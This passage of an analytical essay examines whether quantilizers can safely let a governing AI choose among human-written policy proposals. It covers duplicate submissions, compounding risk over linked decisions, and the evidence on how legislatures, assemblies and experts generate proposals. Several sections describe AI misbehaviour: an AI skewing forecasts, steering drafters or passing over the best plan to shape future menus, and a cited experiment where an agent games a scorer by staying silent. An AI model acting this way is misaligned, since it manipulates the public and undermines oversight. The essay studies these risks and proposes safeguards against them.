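Taylor's theorem still holds when this happens, but the bound becomes too high to be of much use. Suppose the sponsor of the plan with a hidden cost of 100 submits four near-copies of it. Five of the 24 proposals are now harmful, so k rises from 5 to about 21, and the bound at a q of 0.25 rises from 20 to about 83. The quantilizer draws from the top six proposals, which are the original plan, its four near-copies and the wage subsidy, so it picks a harmful plan five times out of six.

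Duplicates can fill a menu even when nobody is trying to cheat. Burke notes that before the 118th Congress, House members had last introduced more than 10,000 bills in 1977, when limits on co-sponsorship led many members who could not add their names to a colleague's bill to introduce their own copy. AI now makes extra drafts easy to produce too. According to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, congressional staff and outside groups use Claude and ChatGPT to write bills. The drafting office received 23,239 requests in the first 13 months of the current Congress, only 5.7 percent more than in the same period of the previous one. Unlike extra bills in Congress, extra proposals on an equally weighted menu would increase the proposer's chance of winning a lottery.

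Duplicates could be merged, but someone would have to decide how similar two proposals must be to count as duplicates, and sponsors could change their copies just enough to keep them separate. If the governing AI did the merging, its errors would affect the weights as well as the scores, and the bound would no longer be independent of the AI's values. Merging can also destroy information, because rival parties independently reaching the same idea is some evidence in its favor, unlike repeated copies from one party.

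Giving each proposing body a fixed weight works better. If each of 20 bodies has 5 percent and divides it among its own proposals, the sponsor of the harmful plan gains nothing by submitting copies, and the bound stays at 20. Five bodies that agree still have a combined 25 percent. The remaining danger is that someone will set up front groups to get more weight, so the right to propose has to depend on something hard to fake.

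Seats in a legislature meet that test. Suppose each of 200 legislators backs one proposal, and each proposal's weight is its share of the 200. A harmful plan with a single backer has a weight of 0.5 percent. With q at 0.25, the AI can choose it at most 2 percent of the time, so even a hidden harm of 100 adds at most 2 to the expected total. This is close to Taylor's original idea because the weights again reflect how many people would choose each option. The bound gives much less protection against harmful policies that many legislators back.

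Even with honest weights, q determines how large a group must be to control the decision. A group that holds a fraction q of the weight wins every time if the AI scores its proposals above all the others. With q at 0.25, a quarter of the legislature is enough, instead of the usual majority. With q at 0.05, a twentieth is enough.

### Drawing first and scoring second

A government could get the same cap with a simpler procedure, in which a public lottery draws four of the 20 proposals and the AI picks the one that scores best. A proposal can win only if the lottery draws it, and four draws are at most four times as likely to include it as a single draw is. The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 4k, as it is for a quantilizer with q = 0.25.

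*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests applying this method to language models by having a model write many answers and keeping the best, but doubts that this is worthwhile. A more selective search is more powerful but also more dangerous, because it moves further from what people ordinarily do, and each improvement takes many more samples. The number of samples hardly matters for policies that people have already written. One reply to the essay argues that the trade-off between selectivity and safety is less important than whether the base distribution is safe, which seems right for policy proposals.

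Drawing four proposals at random from the original menu and choosing the highest-scoring one gives an average score of about 61, compared with 70 for the quantilizer. Both methods choose the harmful plan 20 percent of the time, so their average true values are about 41 and 50. The lower score agrees with Taylor's optimality result that, for the same cap, no method scores higher than a quantilizer.

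In return, drawing first makes the process harder for one sponsor to capture. A sponsor with the six best-scoring of 24 proposals would win every time against a quantilizer with q at 0.25. If the lottery drew four proposals first, that sponsor would win about 71 percent of the time, because the draw would sometimes miss all six. Citizens could also watch the lottery and check the AI's choice by comparing only four proposals. For a government worried about factions, these advantages could be worth nine points.

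### Decisions that build on each other

The bound applies to one decision, but governments make thousands. If the hidden harms of separate decisions simply add up, the same ratio holds for the total. A quantilizer with q at 0.25 causes at most four times the random picker's expected harm on each decision, so its total expected harm is also at most four times as high.

The problem arises when harm depends on a combination of decisions. Suppose that for five years, each year's menu of 20 contains one proposal that weakens a different check on government: the courts, the auditors, the election commission, the press, and the public's power to overrule the AI. Losing any one check would be tolerable, but losing all five would be a disaster. A random picker would have a 1 in 3.2 million chance of choosing all five proposals. If each one scored in the top five on its menu, a quantilizer with q at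 0.25 would have a 1 in 5 chance of choosing it each year, and a 1 in 3,125 chance of choosing all five.

The probability has grown by a factor of 4 at each of five decisions, for a total factor of 1,024. After ten such decisions, the factor would be more than a million. This helps explain MIRI's warning that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, because a rule that is cautious in each decision can still produce a series of decisions that cautious people would almost never make.

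To keep the factor for all five decisions at 4, the AI would have to use a q of about 0.76 each time. On the example menu, its choices would then score about 43 on average, compared with 40 for a random draw, so there would be little point in using the AI. For 20 linked decisions, q would have to be about 0.93.

A generalization of quantilizing handles repeated decisions more efficiently. It limits how much more often the AI brings about each state of the world than some reference way of deciding would. One such state might be that the courts and the auditors have both lost their independence. The AI can depart quite freely from ordinary choices where nothing dangerous would follow, but not where doing so would make some state far more common. Each possible plan gets its average score minus a penalty based on the state whose frequency it increases most. An algorithm can find the best plan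 in time that grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem.

The method needs information that governments lack. Someone has to list all the relevant states in advance and give the probability that each decision leads from one to another. The hidden costs must also depend only on the state, so the guarantee would not cover a harm that depends on how the country reached that state unless the state's description included that history. This might be possible for a small, well-understood system such as a reservoir, but it is not possible for a constitution, at least with present knowledge.

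A cruder repair is an overall budget. A legislature could allow the AI a total factor of 64 over a four-year term for decisions in one linked area, such as the powers of courts and watchdogs. Three decisions at a q of 0.25 would use up the budget, and people would make the remaining decisions in that area. Decisions about school meals and harbor fees could each have their own budget, as long as their harms were separate. People would have to judge which policies are linked, and their mistakes would matter most for combinations nobody had thought of.

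### Predicting proposals instead of collecting them

If a government replaced the actual menu with an AI model of what people would propose, the bound would apply to the model's predictions and would protect the public only as far as those predictions were accurate. A government might use such a model to supply options when real proposals were scarce, or to weight each real proposal by its estimated chance of passing.

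*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why small inaccuracies can matter greatly. The paper studies AI systems that pursue a high score while staying close to a model that imitates trusted people. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator must give some probability to actions those people would never take, because it has too little evidence to rule them out. The system can then seek out those actions to raise its score.

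Suppose no legislator would propose suspending elections for ten years, but the model gives that proposal a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the AI's score mistakenly ranked it first, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 would choose it one time in ten. An AI restricted to policies that legislators had actually proposed would never choose it.

More training data helps little. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealized imitator that considers every pattern a computer could follow and favors the simple ones. Strategies that achieve a nearly perfect score tend to have short descriptions, so this imitator is especially slow to rule them out. Once something simple and unprecedented happens, a system can switch to such a strategy without departing much from the imitator's predictions. More data makes these events rarer, but extremely slowly. Governments face many situations without precedent, and those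 are when they would most want help.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. An AI agent played a teacher talking to a student, and a separate program scored how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent had to stay close to the ordinary Mixtral model, with a fixed limit on its total departure over the conversation. The smaller of the two limits still allowed the agent to concentrate on behavior that the ordinary model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations.

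With the larger budget, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program scored each empty reply a neutral 0.5, which was apparently better than the agent could reliably get by talking. With the smaller budget, the agent moved partway toward silence. GPT-3.5, another AI model, compared the transcripts and preferred the ordinary model's teaching to the agent's 85 percent of the time for the smaller budget and 89 percent for the larger one. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps responding with silence, but the agent could exploit the pattern because it was simple and the model still gave it some probability.

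The experiment tested a budget for total departure rather than a quantilizer, but the two can be compared. Concentrating on something that happens once in 22,000 times is like using a q of 1/22,000, so a single decision at a q of 0.25 is far milder. Over eight linked decisions, however, a q of 0.25 allows a factor of 65,536, which exceeds the agent's smaller budget. Most of the departure in the experiment also came early, when the agent used much of its budget to switch to silence. Staying silent afterward used very little.

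As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that considers all the reasonably plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remaining probability is its chance of asking a person for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, staying close to this imitator is at least as safe as staying close to the people. The imitator asks for help less often over time. But the calculation is far too large to carry out exactly, and how to approximate it is an open problem.

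A menu of actual proposals achieves something similar without solving that problem. A policy that nobody has proposed has probability zero, and if no proposal is good enough, the AI can keep the status quo and ask for more. A government that wants Taylor's bound should therefore collect real proposals and weight them by real votes, rather than predicting either.

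## How well proposals represent human judgment

A government can collect real proposals and still learn little about what the public thinks. The proposals could reflect what people want now, what they would want after hearing and discussing evidence, or what organized groups see an advantage in proposing.

Policies proposed by people can differ greatly from what most people want, or from what they would want after studying the problem. In a region that lost its factories, most residents might want them to reopen. A random group of residents who spent several weekends questioning economists and former managers might decide that the factories could never compete, and prefer wage subsidies. A business association might propose a tax cut that its members had wanted for years before any factory closed. People would have written all three policies, but a governing AI's options would be very different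 depending on which ones it received.

### Keeping issues off the agenda

In the mid-20th century, American sociologists kept finding that a few people held power in local communities, while political scientists found that many groups shared it. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) argued that studying only open decisions misses the power to stop an issue from coming up at all.

Suppose a town council argues about parks and parking but never about pollution from the town's main employer, because its members fear the employer would leave. The council's voting record would show many groups winning and losing, but nothing about pollution. Baumgartner, in *Agenda Setting in Comparative Perspective*, traces a similar idea to the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who thought the struggle over what to fight about was the most basic political conflict.

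An AI that could choose only from this council's proposals would have a coverage gap where pollution policy should be, however accurate its score.

Legislatures also have formal gatekeepers in committee chairs and party leaders, who largely decide which bills get a vote. If the AI could choose only among bills that reached a vote, those leaders would control its options. Letting it choose among all bills would remove that control, but nobody would screen out the bad ones.

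Legislators introduce some bills only to send a message. The National Press Foundation's *How to Report on "Copycat Legislation," from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* explains that many state lawmakers work part-time with few staff and want something to point to when they run for reelection. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a conference paper on more than 600 bills, attributes some of their shared wording to signaling. Message bills are hard to count because sponsors rarely admit that a bill is for show, but there could be many, since about 98 percent of bills introduced in the US House fail.

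A message bill is some evidence of what its sponsor's voters value, but poor evidence that anyone, including the sponsor, thinks the policy would work. A government could discourage such bills by making each sponsor confirm in public that they would accept the text taking effect the next day as written.

### Whose preferences policy follows

The best-known evidence on whose wishes become law covers 1,779 possible changes to US policy that pollsters asked about between 1981 and 2002. The political scientist Martin Gilens estimated how many poor, middle-income and affluent Americans supported each change and checked whether it happened within four years. Gilens and Page used these data in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) and concluded that economic elites and business groups have substantial influence on policy, while average citizens have little or none.

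That conclusion now looks much weaker. Poor and affluent people agree about most policies, so Gilens tried to separate their influence by looking only at policies where their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that this step can make the poor appear to have no influence even when they do.

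In a hypothetical example, some of the policies are more popular with affluent people and others with poor people.

| Support among the poor | Share adopted, if the affluent like the policy more | Share adopted, if the poor like it more | Share adopted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | (no such policies) | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 70% | (no such policies) | 40% | 40% |

Among both the policies the affluent like more and those they like less, more support from the poor goes with a higher chance of adoption. But the policies the affluent like more pass more often and have less support among the poor. In an example of Simpson's paradox, combining the two kinds gives a 40 percent chance of adoption at every level of support from the poor, as if their views made no difference.

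Enns created 1,000 artificial datasets in which the poor and the affluent had exactly equal influence, then applied Gilens's method to them. The method typically produced influence estimates of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, very close to the 0.02 and 0.46 that Gilens found in the real data. When Enns allowed for the higher pass rate of policies that the affluent liked more, the estimates from the real data were 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

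This doesn't prove that their influence is equal. In other artificial data, where only the affluent had any influence, a corrected method still estimated the poor's influence at 0.31, because the two groups' views are closely related. Enns concludes that the data cannot show which income group's views policy follows. Gilens and Page's method, which covers all the policies, doesn't settle the question either, because its results depend heavily on an assumption about survey errors that nobody can check.

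Interest groups' positions are largely unrelated to public opinion, so the data can separate these groups from the public as a whole. Enns finds that support from the public, business and groups such as unions all help predict which policies pass. The estimate for the public is somewhat larger than the one for business, but the difference is not statistically significant.

Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated..."?*, accepts the statistical point but doubts that it changes the political conclusion much. Policies still pass more often when the affluent like them more than others do. Enns replies that this is not always an advantage. In 1986, 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor supported cutting Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, and a better chance of passing would hardly have pleased the other 83 percent of the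 affluent. Gelman and Enns agree that the data don't show anything about the very rich, since "affluent" here means a family income of around $155,000 in 2022, which two schoolteachers could earn together in parts of California.

The practical stakes may also be smaller than the headlines suggested. In an earlier exchange, Gilens argued that affluent people were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favored. Enns replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this result came from about 5 percent of the data, and that giving middle-income people the same success rate would have changed only about 20 outcomes in more than two decades.

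Research from other countries tends to find that influence is unequal. Elkjær and Klitgaard, in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 studies and found that outcomes reflect the preferences of the rich better overall, though results vary considerably between studies. *Rich have a slight edge* reports the same general pattern in cross-country data. Some of this research may share the flaw that Enns found.

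The larger problem with applying these studies to a governing AI is that they examine which policies governments adopt, among those prominent enough for pollsters to ask about, rather than which policies get proposed. A governing AI would take over adoption, so any bias at that step would disappear or be replaced by the AI's own. The proposals it could choose from would still reflect any bias in what gets proposed, and Enns names agenda setting as one of the places where researchers should now look for unequal influence. One reader of Gelman's post suspects that no policy reaches the agenda unless some faction of the richest 1 percent supports it. If so, the AI's options would be narrow even if it treated every citizen's interests equally.

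Political parties help determine which policies are proposed. Schakel and Burgoon (2026), in *The party road to representation*, treat election platforms as a major route by which the demands of rich and poor citizens can reach government. Parties have a strong reason to propose what voters want on the issues that decide elections, and much less reason on issues that voters ignore. How well proposals represent citizens also depends on which parties can make them. Most studies of the United States find that Democrats represent low- and middle-income citizens better than Republicans do, although Gilens found policy equally tilted toward the affluent under both. If several parties contributed proposals, the AI's options would depend less on which party had won the last election.

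### Bills that interest groups write

Legislators sometimes introduce bills that other people wrote. Companies, industry groups and think tanks write model bills, ready-made texts that any legislator can introduce. USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity spent two years investigating how often legislators in the United States introduce them.

Reporters gathered more than 2,100 model bills and used a program to compare them with nearly a million bills from 2010 to 2018. The Center for Public Integrity explains that the program compared a bill with a model only if they shared a keyword, such as "guns" or "abortion." It reduced each word to its root, so that "walked" would match "walking," and then looked for shared strings of at least six words. Bills could score up to 100, based on the longest shared passage and the number of shared strings. The reporters counted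 only bills that scored 80 or more.

At least 10,000 bills met that standard, and more than 2,100 of them became law. More than 4,000 of the copies benefited industry. The reporters estimate that another 10,000 bills below the cutoff were probably copies too. The program could not detect a bill that took the idea but changed the wording, and many groups do not publish their model bills, so the true number is probably higher.

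One model bill, the Asbestos Transparency Act, appeared in at least 32 states and became law in 12. It requires people with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, to seek money from a compensation trust before they can sue a company. The process can take months, and many patients die within a year of diagnosis. The sponsor in Colorado said transparency helps consumers, and he relied on outside experts to explain the bill. One of them co-chaired a task force at the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), the industry-supported group behind the model bill. The sponsor said he had not known that this expert also worked for the US Chamber of Commerce.

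Sponsors often know little about where their bills come from. One Pennsylvania legislator had signed on to 72 copied bills, more than anyone else in the country, and was stunned to find out. Legislators there ask colleagues to co-sponsor bills through short memos that don't have to include the bill's text or name its author. About half of the more than 50 sponsors the reporters interviewed said they knew they had sponsored model legislation.

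Not all model bills are harmful. Some make it easier for members of the military to vote or raise the penalties for human trafficking. Others do very little, such as the "Right to Try" laws that 41 states and then Congress passed to let dying patients seek experimental drugs. Patients had been able to get such drugs since the 1970s, and about 1,000 a year were already doing so through a federal program. A consultant to a for-profit chain of cancer hospitals came up with the name "Right to Try", and the chain helped pay for focus groups to test it.

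*Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* suggests that model bills are a small part of lawmaking. It compares nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from one leading business lobby with all state legislation from 1995 to 2013, counting bills that share a proposal's ideas or its wording. By this measure, legislators derived 10,370 bills from the lobby's proposals, and 1,573 became law. That is about 0.8 percent of all bills introduced and 0.7 percent of all bills enacted, so these bills passed at about the average rate. They were more common in states with part-time legislators, few staff and short sessions.

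*Model Bills, State Imitation, and the Political Safeguards of Federalism* (2022) compared more than 2,400 state bills that challenged national policies with more than 1,000 model bills. Legislators were more likely to write their own text or borrow from another state than to use a model bill. For LGBTQ policies, however, *Model Legislation and the Diffusion of LGBTQ Policies* found extensive borrowing from interest groups, especially for bans on gender-affirming care.

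Even when a state borrows a law from another state, that law may not reflect local judgment. Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022) describes a study that found copied laws work less well than laws a state has adapted to its own needs, but better than no law.

This evidence applies quite directly to a governing AI, because the same legislators would be submitting the proposals. Even if only 1 percent of bills are copied, an AI that picks from the top of the list can magnify their influence. On a menu of 1,000 equally weighted bills, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 chooses at random from the 10 that score highest, so 10 copied bills could take all of those places if they were written to score well.

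Copying also makes agreement misleading. One organization supplied the text of the asbestos bill, but a rule that gave extra weight to ideas reached by many separate groups would treat the bill as the independent judgment of 32 legislatures. Officials could require sponsors to say where each bill came from. They could also use the reporters' method to find matching bills, though rewording would defeat it.

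### Citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen people hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Of the four sources, its design comes closest to capturing what people would want after informed discussion. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate is the largest climate assembly so far by cost and duration. President Emmanuel Macron announced it in 2019 after the Yellow Vest protests against a planned rise in the carbon tax and other policies. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues observed the convention from the inside for *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (2022).

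**How members joined.** The organizers generated 300,000 random phone numbers, reached 11,400 people, and selected 190 of those willing to take part, to fill 150 places. They set quotas for age, sex, education, type of job and where people lived, but not for views on climate change. The members resembled the public in their general political leanings but were more concerned about the environment and more trusting of other people.

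France's prime minister asked the assembly for ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice." A governance committee led by two people from think tanks then divided the work into housing, transport, food, consumption, and labor and production. Because these topics concern how people use energy, the assembly largely passed over how France produces it, including the future of nuclear power.

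The members could still change the agenda, as they did with the carbon tax. In the first session, 72 of the 136 who answered a survey supported raising it. During a debate among economists in the second session, a few members interrupted angrily to say they were not there to make up for the government's failings on the tax. Nobody raised the subject again. By the last session, 57 percent of those voting wanted to wait five years before even discussing an increase. This vote doesn't show the members' informed view, because the discussion that might have informed them had stopped.

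The assembly's members approved 149 measures after nine months. Lawyers and technical advisers turned their ideas into detailed proposals. Giraudet and colleagues had not seen this level of legal help in any other assembly. The members mostly credited these advisers with clarifying their intentions, and few said the advisers had come up with new measures.

The final votes are limited evidence of members' judgment. Members voted on 44 blocks of measures and passed 43, 42 of them with at least 85 percent support. But members could oppose a single measure only by rejecting its whole block, and each had helped write only about a fifth of the measures. Days before the vote, they received rough low-to-high ratings of each measure's effect on emissions, but no estimate of whether the whole package would reach the target.

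Macron had promised to pass on the proposals of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate "without filter," then rejected three of them. When the members met again to judge the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10, although about 20 of them seem to have given zeros in protest. The consultancy Carbone 4 counts 18 of the 149 proposals as adopted unchanged, 26 as not adopted, and the rest as adopted in part. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) is more positive, reporting that the government implemented 20 percent of the recommendations as proposed and another 51 percent in modified form. The government preferred incentives to regulation, and detailed proposals did better than vague ones.

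Averchenkova and colleagues also find that several recommendations had not been part of the established political debate. Such recommendations may be an assembly's most useful contribution to a menu, because they can add options that legislatures and parties leave out.

It is less clear whether the public would have agreed with the members. In surveys of about 1,000 people each, at least 65 percent supported every measure that the members considered for a referendum, but in the second survey only 28 percent trusted randomly chosen citizens to deliberate productively on complex issues. The members voted against sending their technical measures to a referendum. Some argued that the public was less informed than they had become. An assembly is meant to create this gap between what people want now and what they would want if they were informed.

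Ireland's assembly on abortion reached a conclusion that voters later supported. Parliament set the question, and a polling company recruited 99 members to match the population by age, sex, social class and region, with a judge as chair. In 2017, after five weekends of hearings and discussion, 64 percent of the members who voted favored allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. In a referendum the next year, about 66 percent of voters voted to repeal the constitutional ban. Giraudet and colleagues note that voters agreed with the assembly's recommendation in two of the three referendums that followed Irish assemblies. But the abortion question was narrow and familiar, so the members' job was closer to judging a policy than to inventing one.

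CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025) concludes that national climate assemblies have so far had limited influence on policy, perhaps because governments struggle to fit the recommendations into their usual procedures. It adds that policymakers often decide an assembly's format and focus. Giving assemblies the right to add policies to the set an AI chooses from would solve the problem of limited influence, but it would also make control over the question an assembly considers more valuable.

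### Experts

Experts know more than most people about what a policy would do, but they have no special authority on how much its effects matter. Most economists favor a carbon tax as a cheap way to cut emissions. In France, a planned increase in the tax helped set off months of protest from people who thought it unfair to the poor. Economists would probably have included the tax in a list of proposals, while the members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate would have left it out.

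Giraudet and colleagues judge that the convention's measures on buildings and European farm policy strongly reflected expert views, while its measures on speed limits and the food industry were some distance from what most experts had suggested. Members did not adopt all of the experts' priorities, but they were willing to learn from them. In a survey at the last session, 92 percent of members named outside experts among the main sources of their opinions.

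Agreement among experts can mean that the evidence is strong, or only that they trained in the same places and read the same studies. Their shared view deserves less weight when the public disagrees with them about fairness rather than consequences.

A government would also have to decide who counts as an expert. The convention's organizers did not always explain how they chose speakers, and they did not always distinguish scholars from advocates. Speakers usually took turns and could not challenge each other's evidence. The asbestos hearings show how a paid advocate can appear as a neutral authority. Requiring experts to disclose their funding and answer rivals in public would help expose paid advocates and test the evidence.

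### What mixing the sources would do

The table gives a rough judgment of how well each source captures the three things that a menu might represent.

| Source | What people want now | What they would want after informed discussion | What organized groups find useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislatures | Fairly well on issues that reach a vote | Only where hearings and debate are serious | Often, especially where staff are few |
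| Parties | Best on issues that decide elections | Little | Often, since parties need money and allies |
| Experts | Poorly where values are in dispute | The evidence, but not the public's priorities | Depends on who chooses and pays them |
| Citizens' assemblies | Fairly well, apart from who agrees to take part | Best of the four | Less, though organizers frame the question |

Using legislators' bills as the base distribution would give the AI the widest range of options, but also the most untested and copied ones. Party proposals would be fewer and easier for voters to recognize. Experts would propose workable policies that cluster around a few ideas, and assemblies would propose some that professional politicians had overlooked.

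Whether a menu drawn from all four cancels their biases depends on what the biases are. Suppose one party always proposes spending 20 points too little on schools and another always proposes 20 points too much. The average of their proposals is right, but an AI that must choose one whole proposal will be wrong by 20 points either way.

Mixing sources doesn't cancel their hidden costs either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average hidden cost is 2 for experts' proposals, 4 for assemblies', 6 for parties' and 12 for legislators' bills. A menu that weights the four sources equally has an average of 6. A quantilizer with q at 0.25 then has a bound of 24, compared with 8 if the menu came only from experts and 48 if only from legislators. Mixing protects a government that doesn't know which source is best, but it is always worse than using the best source alone.

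The AI's choice can also cancel the benefit of mixing sources. If legislators' bills had the highest scores, they would fill the top quarter, and the quantilizer's expected hidden cost would be 12 even though three quarters of the menu came from safer sources. A government could prevent this by picking a source at random and then letting the AI choose among that source's proposals. Legislators' bills would then win only a quarter of the time, but so would expert proposals, even when they were excellent.

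Mixing sources works much better against omissions. A policy is missing from the combined menu only if every source left it out. If each of the four sources independently had a 50% chance of missing a good idea, all four would miss it only 1 time in 16.

In practice, the sources of proposals are not fully independent. The same model bill can reach dozens of legislatures, the same experts may advise a party and an assembly, and governments set the questions for the assemblies in both France and Ireland. If all four sources avoid an issue for the same reason, adding more sources like them will not produce proposals on it. Letting an assembly choose its own topics would reduce the overlap between the issues it leaves out and those parliament leaves out, although the French members used some of their freedom to drop the carbon tax.

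## How the AI could influence what people propose

A governing AI that cannot write policies can still affect which ones people write. People who want their proposals chosen will study its past choices, read its forecasts and, if the rules allow, ask it for advice. The AI could also persuade the public, whose demands reach parties and legislators, or choose policies that give some proposers more power than others.

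The AI would influence what people propose as a side effect of choosing policies and explaining its choices. It could also do this deliberately, by choosing or arguing in a particular way to affect what people propose next.

| Channel | Influence as a side effect | Influence the AI aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing winners | Proposers copy the plans that won | The AI passes over the best plan to encourage proposals of another kind |
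| Forecasts and reasons | A ministry drops an idea after a gloomy forecast | The AI makes the forecast gloomier so that the ministry will drop the idea |
| Advice to proposers | Drafts move toward what the AI scores highly | The AI steers drafters toward plans it wants on the menu |
| Persuading the public | Voters read the AI's reasons and press their party to agree | The AI argues for a policy so that voters will demand it |
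| Changing who holds power | A subsidy lets one group hire people to write proposals | The AI picks the subsidy because that group's proposals score well |

Any institution that chooses among submissions also influences what people submit. For example, a research funder that rewards one kind of project will receive more applications for it.

An AI would try to influence what people propose only if its score took into account the plans it could choose from later. Suppose plan A scores 50 and plan B scores 48, but B would strengthen a group whose proposals the AI rates highly, so the best plan proposed next year would score 10 points higher than it would under A. An AI that considers only this year's decision picks A, but one that adds up both years picks B, giving up 2 points now to gain 10 later. Restricting the AI to human proposals doesn't prevent this, because people proposed both plans.

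### Forecasts that change what happens

A bank that thinks a customer is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. A governing AI's forecasts would often be performative, because ministries, employers and proposers would act on them.

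An example with invented numbers, adapted from Perdomo and colleagues' biased-coin example, shows how side effects differ from deliberate influence. Suppose employers take a retraining program more seriously when the AI is optimistic about it, so its chance of success is 60 percent plus a fifth of the chance the AI forecasts. If the AI forecasts 50 percent, the true chance is 70 percent. An AI that corrects its forecast after each round would then forecast 70 percent, then 74, then 74.8, and settle at 75 percent, where the forecast is accurate. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast stable.

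The AI could instead choose the forecast with the smallest average squared error, taking its own influence into account. It would then announce 83 percent, although the true chance would be only 77 percent. Exaggerating reduces the error because it makes success more likely, and outcomes that are closer to certain are easier to predict. In the paper's terms this forecast is "optimal," but a government would not want it, because the AI has improved its record partly by influencing the outcomes it forecasts.

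Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model settles quickly if people respond mildly enough to its changes. If they respond strongly, it may never settle. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic could make every driver avoid a road, and the next forecast, of a clear road, could bring them all back.

They also simulated a lender, using records of 18,357 real borrowers. Applicants could alter three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer without becoming more likely to repay. The lender's model settled within a few rounds of retraining when applicants changed their features only slightly, but never settled when they changed them a lot.

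The borrowers' records were real, but a formula generated their responses, and the theory assumes that people always respond the same way to the same model. Proposers have memories and form alliances, so the menus of policies they offer could keep changing even if the AI stayed the same.

Even if the AI and the proposals stopped changing, the menus could still be bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which retraining settles on the worst model available. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of later work, describes methods that slow retraining to prevent large jumps between versions. A government could slow its AI's retraining in this way, but proposers would then have longer to learn each version's weaknesses.

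### How an AI could learn to shape its own menu

A system that recommends news articles can become more accurate by getting better at predicting readers' clicks, or by changing its readers so that they are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when AI systems learn to do the second. It calls an incentive hidden if a system behaves as though it did not exist. A common way to hide the incentive to change future inputs is to train the system to maximize only its immediate reward.

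Researchers tested whether an AI would learn to give up points now to score more later, using a simple game in which it plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. An AI that maximizes only its current score should always defect, so cooperation is a sign that it has learned to take future rounds into account.

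The AI passed the test under ordinary training but often failed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from immediate rewards, but those that happened to cooperate had better records, so they were copied more often. AI trained with Q-learning, another common method, failed in three of five runs even without this selection, apparently because the method attributed the benefit of earlier cooperation to cooperating now.

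In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster too. The extra change appeared only once accuracy passed 60 percent, which suggests that weaker systems could not exploit the opportunity to change readers. The simulation was very simple, and its built-in rules allowed articles to change readers.

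A government could create the same problem by accident. Suppose ten regions use slightly different versions of a governing AI, and every few years the government replaces the versions that had the worst results with copies of those that had the best. If a version's past choices happened to attract high-scoring proposals, it would look successful and the government would copy it, even if no version had ever considered what people would propose later.

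Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by repeatedly moving the AIs between separate copies of the environment, so that each AI's investments benefited its successor. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation. Rotating AIs among regions of one country would face a further problem, because the method assumes that the environments do not affect each other, and such regions do.

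### How quickly a menu could drift

Menus could change quickly even if the AI never tried to change them. Suppose each year's menu resembles the top-scoring half of last year's. A type of policy that always scores in the top half then doubles its share each year until it fills the menu. If it starts at 0.1 percent, it reaches 51 percent after nine years, and if it starts a thousand times rarer, at one in a million, it takes only ten years longer.

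Real menus would also include proposals from people who ignore the AI's choices. The table assumes that the type keeps its original share of these proposals.

| Part of each menu that copies last year's top half | Years until a type that starts at 1% exceeds half the menu | Years until a type that starts at 0.1% exceeds half the menu |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 9 |
| Three quarters | 9 | 15 |
| Half | 99 | 999 |
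| Two fifths | Never (levels off at 3%) | Never (levels off at 0.3%) |

Independent proposals make a large difference once they fill half the menu, because they then offset the yearly doubling. If proposers copied only the top quarter, the type could quadruple each year, and independent proposals would have to fill three quarters of the menu to offset that growth.

Growth like this is good if the type of policy is good, because proposers are learning what works, but it is dangerous if the AI overrates the type. Suppose the type starts at 0.1 percent of proposals and each policy of that type has a hidden cost of 1,000, while all others have none. The average hidden cost is 1, so a quantilizer with q at 0.25 has an expected hidden cost of at most 4. After five years of full copying, the type's share is 3.2 percent and the bound is 128. The danger from repeated draws described earlier arises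 even if the menu stays the same. Here the menu gets worse, and a government that measured the average hidden cost only once would not notice.

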